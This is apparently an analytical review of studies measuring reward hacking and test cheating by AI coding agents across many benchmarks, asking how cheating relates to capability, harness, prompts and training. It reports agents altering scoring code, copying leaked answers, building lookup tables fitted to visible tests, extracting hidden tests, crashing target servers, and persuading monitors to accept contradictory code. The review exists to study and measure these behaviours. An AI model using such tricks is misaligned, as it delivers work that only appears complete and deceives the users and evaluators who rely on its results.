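Among the Opus models, the difference between open and restricted scores grows with ability. Between versions 4.6 and 4.8, the open score rose by almost 15 points but the restricted score by only 6, so more than half of the apparent progress came from access to answers. Jain concludes that this behaviour is far more common in newer, more advanced models, but acknowledges that it does not increase in the same way among the GPT models. Composer 2.5 fits the conclusion even less well. It had the lowest restricted score of the 18 combinations of model and effort that Cursor tested, but the third-largest difference. On SWE-bench Pro, its difference was 20.7 points, the largest in the study.

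More effort did not steadily increase the difference either. For Opus 4.8 it was 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high effort and 9.1 at the maximum.

Whether retrieval is cheating depends on the request. Someone who wants a bug fixed may be glad to have the published fix, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If some of these reject correct solutions, an agent is likely to pass them only by copying the official fix, and part of Opus 4.8's 14-point drop on the benchmark would reflect bad tests instead of missing skill. The leaks themselves seem well established, since the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar ones. Its remedies likewise hide the project history and block access to GitHub.

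### When the gap comes from a lack of skill

*SpecBench* reaches the opposite conclusion from *ImpossibleBench*, partly because it measures something different. Its visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and its held-out tests check the same features in combination. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, almost entirely because they did better on the held-out tests.

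A model can fail the held-out tests without trying to cheat. One agent building a SQL database wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part passed its own tests, but the parts did not share the information they needed to work together. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. *SpecBench* attributes this failure to working on one test at a time, and found deliberate exploits to be rare. Weaker models more often built programs whose features did not work together. This is a reason to be careful about relying on the tests they pass, but it doesn't show that they cheat more.

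A program can show a gap between visible and held-out tests even when neither set was used to build it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision and checked it against a different collection of tests. The compiler scored 97.8% on the visible *SpecBench* tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a compiler should reject, and its original tests contained only valid ones. Compilers that did not work at all had a gap of zero. So the gap does not simply fall as skill rises, because an agent must be good enough to pass the visible tests before it can have a large gap.

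One experiment helps separate a lack of skill from a lack of feedback. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests checked for it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. The agent may have been unable to pass so many tests of closely connected code.

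The comparison between models has other weaknesses. MMLU mainly tests academic knowledge, which is a rough guide to skill at building software. The harness also varied with the model: OpenAI's model ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and the other six in OpenCode. Even Opus 4.6, a strong model running in its developer's own harness, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points.

### Larger programs and longer searches

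The gap depends on the size of the task as well as the model. The tasks in *SpecBench* range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000, measured by the length of a reference solution. The abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and specifies that this is for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. At that rate, the trend line rises by about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. The fit is loose, as code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). But no task under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, while some over 25,000 lines had gaps of 100.

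People tend to give capable models larger tasks, so a strong model could have a smaller gap than a weak one at every task size and still have a larger gap across the tasks it is given.

Each coding agent ran inside an outer loop that repeatedly asked it to improve its program, but this extra search did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. In one run on the C compiler task, the agent first wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a 2,900-line lookup table that returned the expected outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the loop kept it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

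An earlier version of the work, published with *SpecBench*, found a steeper effect when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured how fast the program ran on its own, and the hidden score measured whether it sped up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

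That version also compared three models on two kinds of task, and their order reversed. On the chip programs, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's results improved only the visible score, compared with 81% for Gemini 3 Pro and 71% for GPT-5.1-Codex. On a set of scheduling and packing problems, the rates were 33%, 43% and 56%, in the same order. The second set had only ten problems, and its estimates are uncertain, but the reversal gives reason to doubt that a ranking on one kind of task will hold on others.

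### Attempts that a monitor misses

In its computer-security exercises, AISI counted attempts to cheat whether or not they succeeded, so its measure depends less on a model's skill. The five models it names are GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and AISI found that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. It attributes much of the difference between models to how they were trained, including training meant to make them behave well.

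A comparison of five models can detect only a strong trend. Five models can be ranked by how often they cheat in 120 ways. If capability had no effect, there would still be about a 4% chance (5 in 120) that this ranking matched the capability ranking exactly or with one neighbouring pair swapped. Accepting any looser match would raise that chance above 5%, so a moderate trend could exist without the results being convincing evidence of it. All five are also recent models from two developers, which probably narrows the range of capability.

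Missed cheating could also hide a trend. AISI used a language model to read each record and flag cheating, and AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of one model's attempts and 50% of a more capable model's. If it flags each model in 20% of its runs, the true rates are 25% and 40%.

ImpossibleBench makes this concern reasonable. Every pass on the benchmark is a known case of cheating, and Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86–89% of passes on short contest problems but only 42–65% on the more complex repairs. In one missed case, the monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's claim that code contradicting the task was there for "backward compatibility". These results compare kinds of task, so they do not establish that AISI's monitor misses more cheating from stronger models.

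### One model, several rates

CheatBench shows the widest spread between models. Phan and colleagues averaged ten categories with equal weight, and overall scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

| Agent | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% |
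| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% |

Nine of the categories count attempts. The tenth measures sycophancy, defined as how far a model moves a probability estimate towards the user's stated view or financial interest. The benchmark doesn't measure capability, so the ranking alone cannot show whether more capable models cheat more. It does show that two models of the same generation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, differ by 25 points.

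Each model's average combines very different rates across task categories. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the planted shortcut in five categories, but opened the planted proof in 62% of the mathematics tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 looked at the competitor's work in every knowledge-work task, but cheated in only 2% of the board games. Phan and colleagues ran between ten and forty examples in most categories. With twenty examples, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 73%, so small differences within a category could be due to chance.

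The harness can completely change how the models rank. Each agent normally ran in its own developer's harness, such as Claude Code for Claude. Phan and colleagues also ran six models in a general-purpose harness, Terminus-2, and averaged the results across the nine categories other than sycophancy.

| Model | Developer's harness | General harness |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 41.6% | 96.6% |
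| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.7% | 49.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.8% | 91.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.4% | 86.9% |

Muse Spark, from Meta, went from the lowest rate of the six to the highest. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. Any trend with capability would have to be large to stand out from changes this large, unless every model ran in the same harness. Even then, a general harness may suit some models better than others.

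An explicit reminder also changed how the models ranked. When Phan and colleagues added "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work", GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 47.4% to 4.2% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 16.3%. Muse Spark's fell only from 36.7% to 22.0%, so it went from the lowest of the three to the highest. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose slightly, from 74.9% to 79.6%. Astra therefore appears to cheat rarely when the rule is stated and much more often when it has to infer the rule. This is one reason rates based on explicit rules, like AISI's, may rank models differently from CheatBench.

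### Are newer models worse?

Without a measure of capability, we can use release order as a rough substitute. Phan and colleagues compared two earlier models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) with three current ones (Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) on 69 matched examples from four tasks. The earlier models found fewer of the planted clues (lower exposure) and acted on a smaller share of those they found (lower propensity).

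That is the most direct evidence that recent models differ in their inclination to take shortcuts as well as their skill at finding them. But the pattern is less uniform in the full results for eight tasks, which include more examples than the matched comparison.

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph | 95% | 85% | 0% | 100% |
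| Counting jigsaw pieces | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Creative writing | 95% | 35% | 53% | 100% |
| Drawing competition | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Factoring a number | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Protein design | 5% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Knowledge work | 30% | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| Software engineering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 53% | 56% | 15% | 81% |

The averages and Astra's rate for photographs are calculated from the published figures. The rate rose steeply between the two Google models. The average hardly changed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, because a large increase in protein design offset a large decrease in creative writing. GPT-6 Sol averages about 79% on the same tasks, so the size of the increase at OpenAI depends on which newer model is compared with GPT-5. The rates of GPT-5 and the earlier Google model differed by more than those of GPT-5 and either of its successors.

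Newer Claude models have cheated more than older ones on some tests and less on others. In ImpossibleBench, the newer ones cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. In Cursor's audit, the benefit from retrieved answers rose from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. On CheatBench, Opus 5 cheated in 49% of cases across the nine categories that count attempts, and the newer Opus 5.5 in about 11%. These studies measure different behaviour, so their numbers can't be read as a single trend. Still, the direction changed with the version and the test, even though a steady effect of capability would probably show up across successive models from one developer. That fits AISI's view that the details of training matter a great deal.

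### How well do these tests represent real work?

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including reward hacking. Three of them rated each study on three questions:

- *Construct validity*: does it measure the property it claims to measure?
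- *Content validity*: does it cover all the important aspects of that property?
- *External validity*: do the results carry over to other settings, such as real use?

Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. It rests on two studies, both of which found reward hacking. In one, models trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game went on to rewrite their own reward less than 1% of the time. The other tested reasoning models, and the reviewers questioned its prompts. They searched for studies only up to August 2025, and the systems they cover date from mid-2025 or earlier. They therefore assessed none of the five comparisons here, but the same questions apply to those comparisons.

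The gap in SpecBench includes ordinary lack of skill, which makes weak models seem more prone to cheating, whereas passing ImpossibleBench requires skill, which makes them seem less prone to it. These opposite biases could explain much of the disagreement between the two trends. AISI and CheatBench count attempts, which come closer to measuring propensity to cheat, though an agent still has to notice a shortcut before it can take it.

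Three of the five studies cover only programming, and a fourth covers only computer security. CheatBench covers a much broader range of tasks, and it finds that a model's cheating rate in one category poorly predicts its rate in another. This suggests that the narrower studies' results may not hold for other kinds of tasks.

The third question is the hardest. ImpossibleBench and CheatBench include deliberate opportunities to cheat, and a low CheatBench score shows only that an agent did not take the ones provided, though it might still take others. The opportunities in Cursor's audit arose by accident from the way people store and publish code, so they resemble real work more closely. But most programmers do not ask an agent to fix a bug that someone has already fixed.

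Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Phan and colleagues looked for runs in which the agent remarked that a shortcut might be bait or that someone was testing its honesty. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs with such a remark and 62.3% of those without, so the agents that voiced suspicion did not behave better. This comparison cannot show how suspicion affects cheating, because an agent that has found the bait has both more reason to suspect a test and more chance to cheat. It also misses any agent that recognised the test but did not mention it.

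## What besides capability decides how often agents cheat?

In CheatBench, the same model's cheating rate could change severalfold with the harness or the wording of the request, so a difference between two models may have little to do with their ability. Several experiments keep the model the same and vary something else, such as task difficulty. They show how other causes can hide an effect of capability or be mistaken for one.

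### Harder tasks

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in word games and puzzles and wrote software to record each use, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether an agent cheated. The agent plays through a set of tools and can also browse a small file system. One shortcut is a file that contains the solution. Another is a bug in the game's source code, which the agent can read. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the faulty program fills out any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word.

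Five models played three games at five levels of difficulty. The harder versions allowed fewer guesses in Wordle (two instead of six), used more disks in the Tower of Hanoi (seven instead of three), or shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. The shortcuts were the same at every level. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. In one Wordle game with two guesses, a model read the source code, planned to use a bug, then opened a file containing the answer and guessed the word.

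A harder task might make an agent more willing to cheat, but it might also take longer and so give the agent more time to find a shortcut. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. Wordle is better for telling these explanations apart because its harder games are shorter. The general pattern is more reliable than any single rate, because each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, and an observed rate of 50% is then compatible with a true rate anywhere between 19% and 81%.

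*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks closer to office work, such as cleaning data, searching service logs and speeding up programs. Every task can be solved honestly. Cheating includes copying answers from the grader's files, altering the test, and inventing the results of a skipped step. Each task has a standard and a hard version. Successful honest runs typically took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. The table shows eight of the 13 models.

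| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

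All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions of the tasks. Thaman concludes that training suppresses cheating only while honest work remains manageable. The evidence for this is weak for the two Claude models that never cheated on the standard tasks, because their increases are small enough to be chance. The hard versions also add decoy files and hidden checks, so they may differ in more than the amount of honest work required, although the paper describes the available exploits as unchanged.

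The smallest rates are hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. The paper describes ten examples of each of four kinds of task for each model, with up to six scored steps per example, plus 35 longer chains of tasks. One kind of task could therefore supply at most 95 observations, so a single case of cheating would be more than 1% of them. Yet the paper reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one kind. This cannot be a simple proportion of the runs described, so differences of one or two percentage points between models deserve little weight. The larger differences are probably more reliable.

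Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to cheat. An agent that cheats on 2% of steps will cheat at least once in about 4% of two-step chains and 10% of five-step chains, even if it is no more inclined to cheat in the longer ones. In Thaman's results, the average rate for five-step chains was 8.1%, but the rate jumped at the fifth step rather than rising evenly. That is the first step whose result the agent cannot check for itself.

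Difficulty does not always increase cheating. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven coding agents small prediction tasks with shortcuts in the data:

- *Repeated entities*: the same users or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up an entity's past results instead of predicting from its measurements.
- *Near-copies*: the public test contains rows almost identical to training rows, with the same answers.
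- *Coin flips*: the answers are random, so no honest method can reliably beat 50% accuracy.

A hidden test removes each shortcut. The average rate of reward hacking was 82.5% with repeated entities, 72.5% with near-copies and only 16.3% with coin flips, even though honest improvement is impossible on the coin-flip task. The likely reason is that the other shortcuts are much easier, since an agent can use them with an ordinary prediction method, whereas raising the coin-flip score means fitting the particular public answers. The judges' instructions also excluded agents that looked at those answers but submitted a clean solution. How often agents cheat seems to depend on how hard the honest route is compared with the shortcut.

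Agents also cheated less often when they had more data. Across the three tasks, the rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because a real pattern is easier to learn from more data. The rate did not fall this way with repeated entities, where looking up past results remained the easiest way to get a high score.

Task difficulty can make the effect of capability on cheating look better or worse than it is. Gabor and colleagues ran ten models on *EvilGenie* in the same harness and found no significant overall trend with release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking fell as the models solved more of the problems. But all the models faced the same problems, and Gabor and colleagues warn that the models that solved more of them may still cheat on harder tasks.

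As in the earlier worked model, a stronger agent needs fewer shortcuts on the same tasks, so it can appear more honest on a fixed benchmark even if it isn't. Someone who always gave the newest model the hardest work might instead find that newer models appear less honest.

### Shortcuts that are easier to find

Roth and colleagues varied only how hard a shortcut was to find, by hiding the Wordle solution at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, while at the hardest, the agent had to find an encrypted file among many decoys and then find the key. Each model played 30 times at each level, and the models cheated less often as the file became harder to reach.

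Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file every time the prompt gave its location and never when they had to look for it. They probably looked honest at the harder levels only because they had not found the file, though they may also have taken being told the location as permission to open it. A model that explored more thoroughly would have looked less honest than these two even if it was no more willing to cheat.

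Memory can produce a similar effect. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive", though a simpler explanation is that the models now knew where to look. Single-game tests would have missed much of this cheating, so giving an agent a longer memory could make it appear less honest than before.

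An agent that hardly starts a task will also look honest. In Prasad and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. It reward hacked in 20.8% of all its runs, the lowest rate of the seven agents, but in 46.8% of the runs where it recorded at least one experiment. The records do not show whether the model made little effort or its provider returned empty or incomplete responses. Either way, the lower figure is a poor measure of how willing it was to cheat.

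Some tasks have a shortcut that almost any competent agent will notice. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, has a set of research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes one in which the agent must speed up a training script while leaving the resulting model nearly unchanged. The agent can skip the training and copy a finished model supplied for comparison. METR reported cheating rates of almost 100% on this task. Across all of RE-Bench, the rate for OpenAI's o3 was 30%, according to Roth and colleagues. A benchmark's average cheating rate therefore depends partly on how many of its tasks have such an obvious shortcut.

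### Telling agents not to cheat

Explicitly banning cheating has worked unevenly. *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, published by METR in June 2025, reports a test of five prompts. Agents cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in between 70% and 95% with the others. Differences of that size are hard to interpret without a large sample. If each prompt had twenty runs, for instance, an observed rate of 80% would be compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%. The test found no wording that reliably stopped the cheating, but it cannot show which prompt was best.

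Stricter prompts had a clearer effect in Roth and colleagues' games. One prompt only told the agent to win, another also told it to follow the rules, and a third forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. In 30 runs per model for each type of prompt, all five models cheated less as the instructions became stricter, although some cheating remained under the ban. Pressure had little effect, and Claude and Gemini cheated less when the prompt threatened to replace them for losing, which Roth and colleagues did not expect.

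Prasad and colleagues ran every task both with and without a validity rule. The rule told the agent to discard any improvement that seemed to depend on leaked data, duplicates, repeated entities or similar shortcuts, and to report the problem. The rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it. (The study's headline figure of 57.1% combines the two conditions.) These averages come from 1,258 runs, so the small decrease is unlikely to be chance.

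Models differed widely around this average. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four models showed no significant change. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, though that could be chance. GPT-5.4 therefore had a higher rate than DeepSeek without the rule but a much lower one with it. If more capable models generally respond better to explicit rules, capability will appear to reduce cheating more in studies that state the rules than in studies that don't.

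Some of the cases counted here are not deliberate violations, because the judges were also told to count ordinary optimisation that happened to produce a solution suited only to the public test. An agent might try several standard methods and keep the one with the best score, without ever noticing the near-copies that made it work. In 59% of the 681 runs that both of the study's main AI judges classed as reward hacking, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method in its notes. In many of the other runs, the agent noted only general concerns about whether the result would hold on new data.

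Small experiments on prompts can mislead. In earlier work on a different benchmark, Prasad and colleagues found cheating in two of three runs, and in none of three once they told the agent to log its experiments. Even if the instruction had no effect, both cheating runs would fall in the group without it one time in five. In the main study, all the agents had instructions to keep a log, and most still cheated. Asking them to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help either. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents reward hacked in 40 of 71 with this request and 35 of 63 without it.

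### Ambiguous instructions

The wording of a task can also mislead an agent about what counts as success. In the best-known example, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues asked agents to "win against a powerful chess engine" (*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, 2025). Besides making moves, the agents could inspect and change the files that ran the game. No language model of the time could beat the engine by ordinary play. Some agents rewrote the position on the board or replaced the engine. OpenAI's o3 used such methods in 88% of runs and o1-preview in 36%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

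These results might show that the agents cared more about winning than about playing chess, or that they mistook the exercise for a hacking puzzle. The exercise resembles one because it has an unbeatable opponent, an instruction to win, and access to the machine that runs the game. In a hacking puzzle, a workaround is the intended solution, so an agent that made this mistake might still have been trying to do what the user wanted.

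Phan and colleagues reran a later chess test and found that changing one sentence of the prompt removed most of GPT-6 Astra's cheating. This supports this explanation, because the change didn't affect the model's ability. If more capable models are better at guessing what a puzzle's author intends, an ambiguous prompt could make them look less honest than weaker models.

The same doubt applies to Roth and colleagues' games. The prompt states that the agent can use the file system, lists the tools for doing so, and adds that file operations do not count as turns. The standard prompt does not put any file off limits. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided against guessing a short word because that would break the rules, then looked for where the game stored the secret word. It seems to have accepted the stated rules as binding but assumed that anything they did not mention was allowed.

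Gabor and colleagues suggest that how often agents cheat also depends on what is wrong with the test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers to a third or more of the ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, but cheated in only around 0% and 5% of cases in one comparable set of *ImpossibleBench* results. The expected answers in *EvilGenie* were often one of several correct answers, whereas those in *ImpossibleBench* were wrong. Agents may be more likely to copy an answer that the user would accept as correct. However, the two studies also gave agents different instructions, so the comparison does not show that this is the reason.

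Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think that many of the hacks were deliberate. Agents often repeated the same hack, and their written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the rules just before they broke them. Repetition is weak evidence, because an agent that believed it was allowed to open a file would also open it again. The written reasoning is more convincing. During a Tower of Hanoi game, o3 wrote that it could "cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily", which is hard to explain as confusion about the rules.

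A better test is to remove the ambiguity and see how much cheating remains. Some cheating remained in the chess rerun, in the games with an explicit ban, and in more than half of the prediction tasks with a validity rule. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains much of some headline rates, especially in chess, but not all of the cheating. Real requests are often ambiguous too. An agent that always picks the interpretation that scores higher, without asking or telling the user, can deliver work that only appears complete, even if it meant no harm.

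### Removing the shortcuts

Researchers can change what the agent is able to do instead of changing the request. Thaman compared an ordinary test environment, where the agent could read grading scripts and other files near the task, with one that had four extra protections. Thaman also tested each protection on its own.

| Protection | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Changing file names or intermediate values in each run | 5.2% |
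| Checking that the agent really carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Hiding files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Protecting the grading files and rejecting malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the protections reduced the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of its original level. If each had removed the same share of cheating regardless of the others, the rate would have been about 1.3%. The actual rate was slightly lower, perhaps because an agent blocked from one route can try another unless all of them are closed.

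The share of tasks completed correctly fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In many cases, the agents that cheated could probably have done the work. In one log-searching task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, while the honest method took about eight. When o3 couldn't access that file, it solved the task properly. Some of the other cheating runs may have failed in both environments, so the success rate alone doesn't show how many agents switched to honest work.

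These protections reduce an agent's opportunities to cheat, but the results do not suggest that they make it less willing to. If newer models face better-protected tests than older ones, cheating will appear to fall as capability rises. Cheating could also rise with capability. Thaman expects models to find subtler exploits as they improve, so an environment that is secure against today's agents may be easy for later ones to exploit.

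A shortcut in the data is harder to remove. An agent needs the training rows to learn anything, so hiding the near-copies in Prasad and colleagues' task would mean changing the dataset. A hidden test can still reveal the problem afterwards, but only if someone has built one without the near-copies.

### How developers train their models

Models with similar ability can cheat at very different rates under the same conditions. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their rates of cheating on standard tasks were 0% and 11.8%. Every model had the same prompt and basic harness, so neither can explain the difference. The success rates can overstate ability, because an answer copied from the grader's files still counts as correct, but the two models seem close enough in ability that something else must explain most of the difference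 in cheating.

The difference can be just as large between models from one developer. In Roth and colleagues' wider comparison of 12 models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-Codex won nearly the same share of the games in which they did not cheat (52.3% and 52.6%), but their average cheating rates were 8.5% and 23.3%. Across all 12 models, the correlation between win rate in honest games and cheating rate is weak (about 0.33), and it falls to 0.08 without Gemma 4, the weakest player. Win rate in honest games is an imperfect measure of ability, because a model that cheats mainly in the hardest games is scored on the easier ones.

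Training is an obvious possible cause of these differences, but the models also differ in size, data and design. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero allow a closer comparison because they share an architecture and the same initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. V3 was then trained mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. On standard tasks, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and the difference was large on all four kinds of task.

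The comparison is good evidence that later training affects how often agents cheat, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or the examples of good answers may have taught V3 not to. The models also differ in capability, since R1-Zero completed 81.2% of tasks and V3 completed 77.8%, though that gap is small compared with the twentyfold difference in cheating.

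Thaman finds a similar pattern at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by sorting each company's models by how much reinforcement learning dominated their training. This evidence is weaker because the sorting requires judgement. Thaman places Claude 3.7 Sonnet closer to the reasoning group than Claude Sonnet 4.5 is, although Sonnet 4.5 is newer and was also trained with reinforcement learning. If the Anthropic models were sorted by release date instead, the same results would show cheating falling as models improved.

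Other tests suggest that Anthropic's newer models cheat less. *EvilGenie* compares its results with Anthropic's own tests, in which an automatic classifier flagged reward hacking in 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. *EvilGenie* itself found a rate of 0% for Sonnet 4.5. Training meant to discourage cheating could explain the drop, but capability also rose between the two versions, and an outsider cannot separate the effects.

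The strongest evidence comes from controlled training experiments. In one by the Qwen Team, adding a monitor almost eliminated passes with suspicious behaviour. Training choices can therefore produce differences at least as large as those between commercial models. This makes them a plausible explanation for the differences between developers, but does not prove that they are the cause in any particular case.

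A model trained to avoid one kind of cheating may still use another. Four models appear in both Roth and colleagues' comparison and Prasad and colleagues' study. The table shows how often each used three types of shortcut.

| Model | Opening a hidden solution file | Exploiting a bug in a game | Using a shortcut in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 69% |
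| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 62% |

The first column is based on 55 runs per model, the second on 25 and the third on about 180. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never opened the solution file but used a shortcut in the data in more than two-thirds of its runs. Opening a file of answers is obvious cheating, which training may have taught these models to avoid. Shortcuts in data look more like ordinary technique, and an agent can use one without realising it. A model trained mainly against obvious cheating could therefore be the most honest on one benchmark and one of the least honest on another, even though its capability is the same on both.

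## Are the unintended routes becoming more elaborate and more harmful?

A cheating rate counts opening an answer file and breaking into another company's servers as one case each, so it cannot show whether agents have found new kinds of unintended routes or whether the new routes do more damage. Answering those questions requires looking at individual cases. Ordered by the steps and knowledge they required, the published cases range from a few lines of altered code in 2025 to several days of joint work by hundreds of agents in July 2026.

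### Altered scoring code and borrowed answers

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) takes most of its examples from OpenAI's o3. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found and returned that answer. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. On a third, it replaced the function that judged its programs with one that always gave full marks.

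These methods required good programming knowledge but few steps, and their effects stayed inside the test. They were easy to spot because o3 described them openly and the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways. METR called the behaviour "relatively benign (if annoying)". When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, so it is unlikely to have misunderstood what the user wanted in that case.

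METR found reward hacking in only 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, far below the rate on RE-Bench. METR suggested that hacking was easier on RE-Bench because the agent could read the entire scoring function, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

Some routes took even less skill. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, described what CAISI found by searching the records of its past evaluations. The percentages show how many runs passed by cheating, and CAISI treats them as lower bounds.

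| Tasks | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| Software repair | Disabled the checks inside a test | 0.2% |
| Security puzzles | Found published answers or walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| Attacks on vulnerable servers | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8% |

Crashing a server was the most common of these. It takes little ingenuity but would do real damage outside a test, so even simple routes can be harmful.

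### Eleven hours or 270?

A year after its report on o3, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it recovered hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

These routes required more work than o3's because the agent had to obtain information that the evaluator had withheld. They also weaken one of the main ways to measure the gap. An agent that can extract held-out tests can fit its work to them, which makes the tests another proxy.

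METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent can run. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

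| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

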